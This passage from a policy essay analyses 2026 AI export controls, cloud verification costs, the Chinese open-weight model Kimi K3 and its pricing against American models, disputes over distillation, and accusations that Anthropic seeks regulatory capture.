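That second figure comes from an opponent of the rule. But even a much lower set-up cost would burden small providers more, because building a verification system costs almost as much for a thousand customers as for a million. Spending $1 million would take a tenth of the yearly revenue of a hosting company that brings in $10 million. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could spend 50 times as much and use only 0.1 percent of it.

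Commerce knew that four large providers dominated the market and that most resellers were small. It still refused to exempt small providers, arguing that leaving them unregulated could let malicious actors attack the entire network.

Resellers would also have had to share information about their customers with the company that owns the servers, which may sell to the same customers directly. The coalition warned that this could undercut the resellers' business.

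A compute threshold removes most of this burden. A customer that rents 758 H200s, the November 2026 threshold, would pay about $33 million a year at Heim and Egan's price of $5 per chip-hour. A $1 million checking system would cost 3 percent of that one customer's yearly rent. The exception would be a small provider that has to add up many small Chinese accounts, as the November rule may require.

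### Rules that favor American cloud companies

Export controls can also favor large firms by restricting who can get chips. In January 2025, Patel, Nishball and Xie called the AI Diffusion Rule "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google" in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*. They expected these companies to qualify easily for a status that would let them build data centers in most countries. To keep this status, a company had to hold at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and close allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one other country.

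A local company in Malaysia or India would have had to apply for a separate status for each country or compete for a share of the national quota. A single cluster of 20,000 Nvidia GB200 chips could have used up the whole quota.

A company that benefits from a rule did not necessarily write it. A government worried about smuggling might prefer Microsoft to an unknown company in Johor because it can inspect and punish Microsoft more easily. The rule has the same effect on the company in Johor, whoever wrote it.

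The November 2026 rule repeats this pattern on a smaller scale. It exempts American buyers from the license that their local competitors in Malaysia and four other countries now need.

### Whether customers go elsewhere

According to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, commenters on the 2024 proposal warned that honest AI developers might move to foreign clouds to avoid the checks. Nobody could test this, because the rule never took effect. Such a move is plausible for a small customer who values privacy and can switch quickly, but less plausible for a company that needs thousands of chips, since it has fewer providers to choose from and has probably already given its bank the same documents.

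The November 2026 rule is different because it applies to American chips in foreign data centers. A Chinese company that loses its contract in Singapore can't avoid the rule by renting Nvidia chips in Dubai. Early reports therefore show companies halting business more than moving it elsewhere. *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) describes a report that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis also found that banks had put related loans on hold.

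Malaysia has a lot to lose. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth RM123.5 billion (S$38.9 billion). In the article, a property consultant said that capital "has not fled the market" but that projects relying on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project thought up to half of the future capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". These are two people's impressions from the rule's first week, and some projects may recover once BIS grants licenses.

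American cloud companies are the most likely to benefit for now, because they can still get chips in countries such as Malaysia, where a local operator with no Chinese customers may be waiting for servers it has already paid for. Such an operator might doubt BIS's statement that the United States remains committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology".

Chinese chipmakers could also benefit. SemiAnalysis expects some Chinese developers to train models in China and run them abroad. Training in China seems to be getting easier. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, entirely on Chinese chips. DeepSeek's V4 can run on Huawei's processors.

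The supply of high-bandwidth memory still limits how many chips Huawei can make. In an earlier study, SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make millions of chips in a year and then run short of this memory. Chinese companies that lose access to American chips will probably buy what Huawei can make, but there is little sign that customers outside China are doing the same. Patel and colleagues had already rejected the idea that the Diffusion Rule would help Huawei gain influence abroad.

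Restrictions on models can also worry foreign customers. After the June 2026 order that took Fable 5 offline, the British government began assessing the cost of losing access to American models, according to a Financial Times report cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). Z.AI saw an opportunity and announced GLM-5.2 days after the order, with a statement that advanced AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules".

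### Kimi K3

A month later, another Chinese model caused much greater alarm. Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised to publish its weights by July 27. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was the largest open-weight model yet. Many observers had not expected a Chinese company to come so close to the best American models for another six months.

In blind comparisons, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for building the visible part of websites, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Overall, K3 performed slightly worse than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Moonshot's own tests.

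The testing company Artificial Analysis largely agreed. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reports that K3 scored 57 on the company's general index, compared with 60 for Fable 5, 59 for Sol and 56 for Claude Opus 4.8. K3 also made up answers more often than its predecessor, Kimi K2.6. British and American government testers later found K3 much further behind in hacking.

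Investors reacted quickly. On July 17, shares in TSMC fell 7 percent, SoftBank 9 percent and Nvidia 1.2 percent, although chip stocks had already been falling. Z.AI, a Chinese competitor of Moonshot, lost almost 30 percent, which suggests that investors also expected K3 to take customers from other Chinese developers.

Officials in Washington talked about restricting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that models from China should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios pointed out that there were no detailed safety standards for American models yet.

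Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of output for K3, nearly four times the price of K2.6 and the same as Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's mid-range model. Fable 5 cost $50 for the same amount.

### What a business pays

Suppose a company uses AI to answer a million customer emails a year. For each one, it gives the model 10,000 tokens of records and instructions and gets 1,000 tokens back. That adds up to 10 billion tokens of input and 1 billion of output.

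| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | $8 / $40 | $120,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (closed) | $3 / $15 | $45,000 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | $3 / $15 | $45,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | $0.95 / $4 | $13,500 |

The Fable price is from November 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*), and the other three are from July. All four prices are for new input. Developers heavily discount repeated input, so the real bills would probably be lower.

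The company would save $75,000 a year by choosing K3 over Fable 5.2. If the government banned K3, the company could switch to Sonnet 5 for the same price, but Sonnet 5 performs less well. The company would lose more if it relied on K2.6 and the government banned that model, but a limit on only the most capable models would probably leave K2.6 available.

Token prices can be misleading because some models use more tokens than others for the same task. In Artificial Analysis's tests in July, K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04, although Sol's output price was twice as high. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04, so the biggest savings come from less capable open models.

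Running K3 privately would cost this company far more. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, too much for one server with eight H200s. Two servers, rented all year at $5 per chip-hour, would cost about $700,000. That makes sense for a business with perhaps 16 times as many emails, or one that cannot let its data leave the building. Most others would use a hosting company, and because anyone may host a published model, hosts have to compete on price.

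Closed models also compete with each other. In November, Anthropic cut Fable's prices of $10 and $50 by 20 percent. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Fable was then priced 20 percent below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and describes a price war in the industry. Open models may have contributed to the cut, but nobody has measured how much.

### Who uses Chinese models

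In the week of K3's launch, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between suppliers, all came from Chinese companies. DoorDash uses Kimi for what its chief technology officer calls "lower-level work". Cursor, an American maker of coding software, acknowledged in March that it had built its Composer 2 agent on Kimi K2.5.

OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, so its rankings probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by August, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites.

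These figures are compatible, because a model can handle most of the work but account for little of the spending. If the company in the example sent 80 percent of its emails to K2.6 and the hardest 20 percent to Fable 5.2, Anthropic would still receive 69 percent of the company's spending on the two models.

Good figures on American open models are harder to find. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month, but one user may download a model many times, and another may download it once and serve it to thousands of people.

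The signatories of the July letter warned that restricting open models could "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas" (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). The usage figures support this warning as it applies to limits on American models, since customers could easily switch to Chinese ones. A ban on Chinese models would raise costs for companies like DoorDash but might help American developers of open models, such as Amazon, by removing their strongest competitors.

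### The distillation dispute

American officials and companies say Chinese developers caught up partly through distillation, which means training their models on the answers of American ones. A billion tokens of answers from Fable 5 would have cost $50,000 in July, much less than experts would charge to write them. But a developer still needs chips to train a base model before distillation.

Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against its Claude models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his agency considers Chinese distillation a form of intellectual-property theft. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

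In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). American critics of Anthropic also call it standard, and say the company has little right to complain because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. Anthropic may be hypocritical, but that has no bearing on whether the Chinese companies did what it accuses them of.

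It is uncertain how much distillation helped narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one of several factors. None of them gave a figure.

The second view fits better with what outsiders can see of K3. Copied answers may improve a model's skills, but they do not explain how Moonshot trained such a large model or made it cheap to run. K3 divides its weights into 896 groups, called experts, and uses only 16 of them at a time, which saves a lot of computation. Gordon also attributes low Chinese prices to cheaper electricity and a willingness to accept thin profits. Export controls may have contributed too, by forcing developers to use weaker chips more efficiently.

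Which restrictions are fair depends on whether and how a company copied a competitor's model. If it broke into accounts or used false identities to do so, penalizing that company prevents theft. The penalty should apply whether or not the company publishes its weights, because a closed model can also be a copy. A ban on all Chinese open-weight models would also punish developers that had copied nothing, and would mainly protect American companies from competition. Supporters of open models told Axios they feared that treating distillation as theft would lead to this result.

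Breaking a model's terms of use is also different from stealing the model. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing ones. A customer who pays for the answers and uses them this way has broken a contract, but the condition exists to protect the seller from competitors. Governments therefore need a better reason than a breach of contract to keep the resulting model out of the market.

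### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI czar, accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. In August 2026, he wrote that a federal agency for testing models would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the offices where Americans queue for driver's licenses. He predicted long waits and said China would not impose such delays on its developers.

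Raschka estimates that the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, was 93 days behind the best closed models in December. If American developers had to wait 30 days for approval and Chinese developers did not, the wait would use up about a third of that lead.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or cover only the most capable models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but said open models only partly solve this because they also need a lot of computing power.

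Such exemptions address the concern about start-ups well, because start-ups would not have to test their models. They do less for companies that can build a frontier model and want to release its weights, such as Amazon or Moonshot, which are the competitors Anthropic has most reason to fear. Those companies would face the full tests and, unlike Anthropic, could not pass them by adding filters on their own servers.

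Kahn defends regulation by comparing AI companies to restaurants in San Francisco. The city has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, though big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but very few companies can train a frontier model, so losing one or two would reduce competition much more than losing a few restaurants.

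Anthropic's record in Massachusetts is mixed evidence. It endorsed a bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements, so Anthropic was willing to accept costs that its main competitor was not. But a rule that costs every company the same amount still favors those with the most money, and Anthropic has enough revenue to pay for the tests easily.

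Whether a testing law led to regulatory capture would depend largely on its details. If the government paid for the tests, published the criteria and set a firm deadline for a decision, incumbents would gain little from the rule, and the queue Sacks described would be shorter.

### What each company sells

Most companies take positions that suit their business, though not all of them do.

| Company | What it mainly sells in AI | Position | Fit with its interests |
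|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Opposes early limits on open weights and remote "kill switches" in chips | Close: wider use of AI and fewer controls mean more sales |
| Microsoft | Computing power and software | Signed the July letter, but proposed licensing large data centers in 2023 | Close: it can host open models and could meet the license conditions |
| OpenAI and Google | Closed models | Signed the July letter | Partial: open models compete with their own |
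| Anthropic | Closed models | Wants mandatory testing, chip controls and action against distillation | Close, but the tests would cover its own models and it opposes a ban on Chinese ones |
| Z.AI | Access to models whose weights it publishes | Supports testing and staged release | Partial: both delay its own releases |

Companies' commercial interests don't determine whether their arguments are right. A chipmaker can profit from a policy that is also good for the public, and a company can be right about biological weapons even if it fears competition. Researchers can test whether a model helps a beginner grow a virus without knowing who paid for the lobbying.

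A company's commercial interests matter more when outsiders can't check its claims. People had good reason to doubt Moonshot's own test results for K3 until Artificial Analysis ran independent tests. Customs records and criminal charges cast doubt on Nvidia's claim that there was no evidence of smuggling. Anthropic's account of distillation is harder to check because the best evidence is in its own customer logs. If Anthropic wants the government to restrict competitors on that basis, it should first let independent auditors examine the logs.
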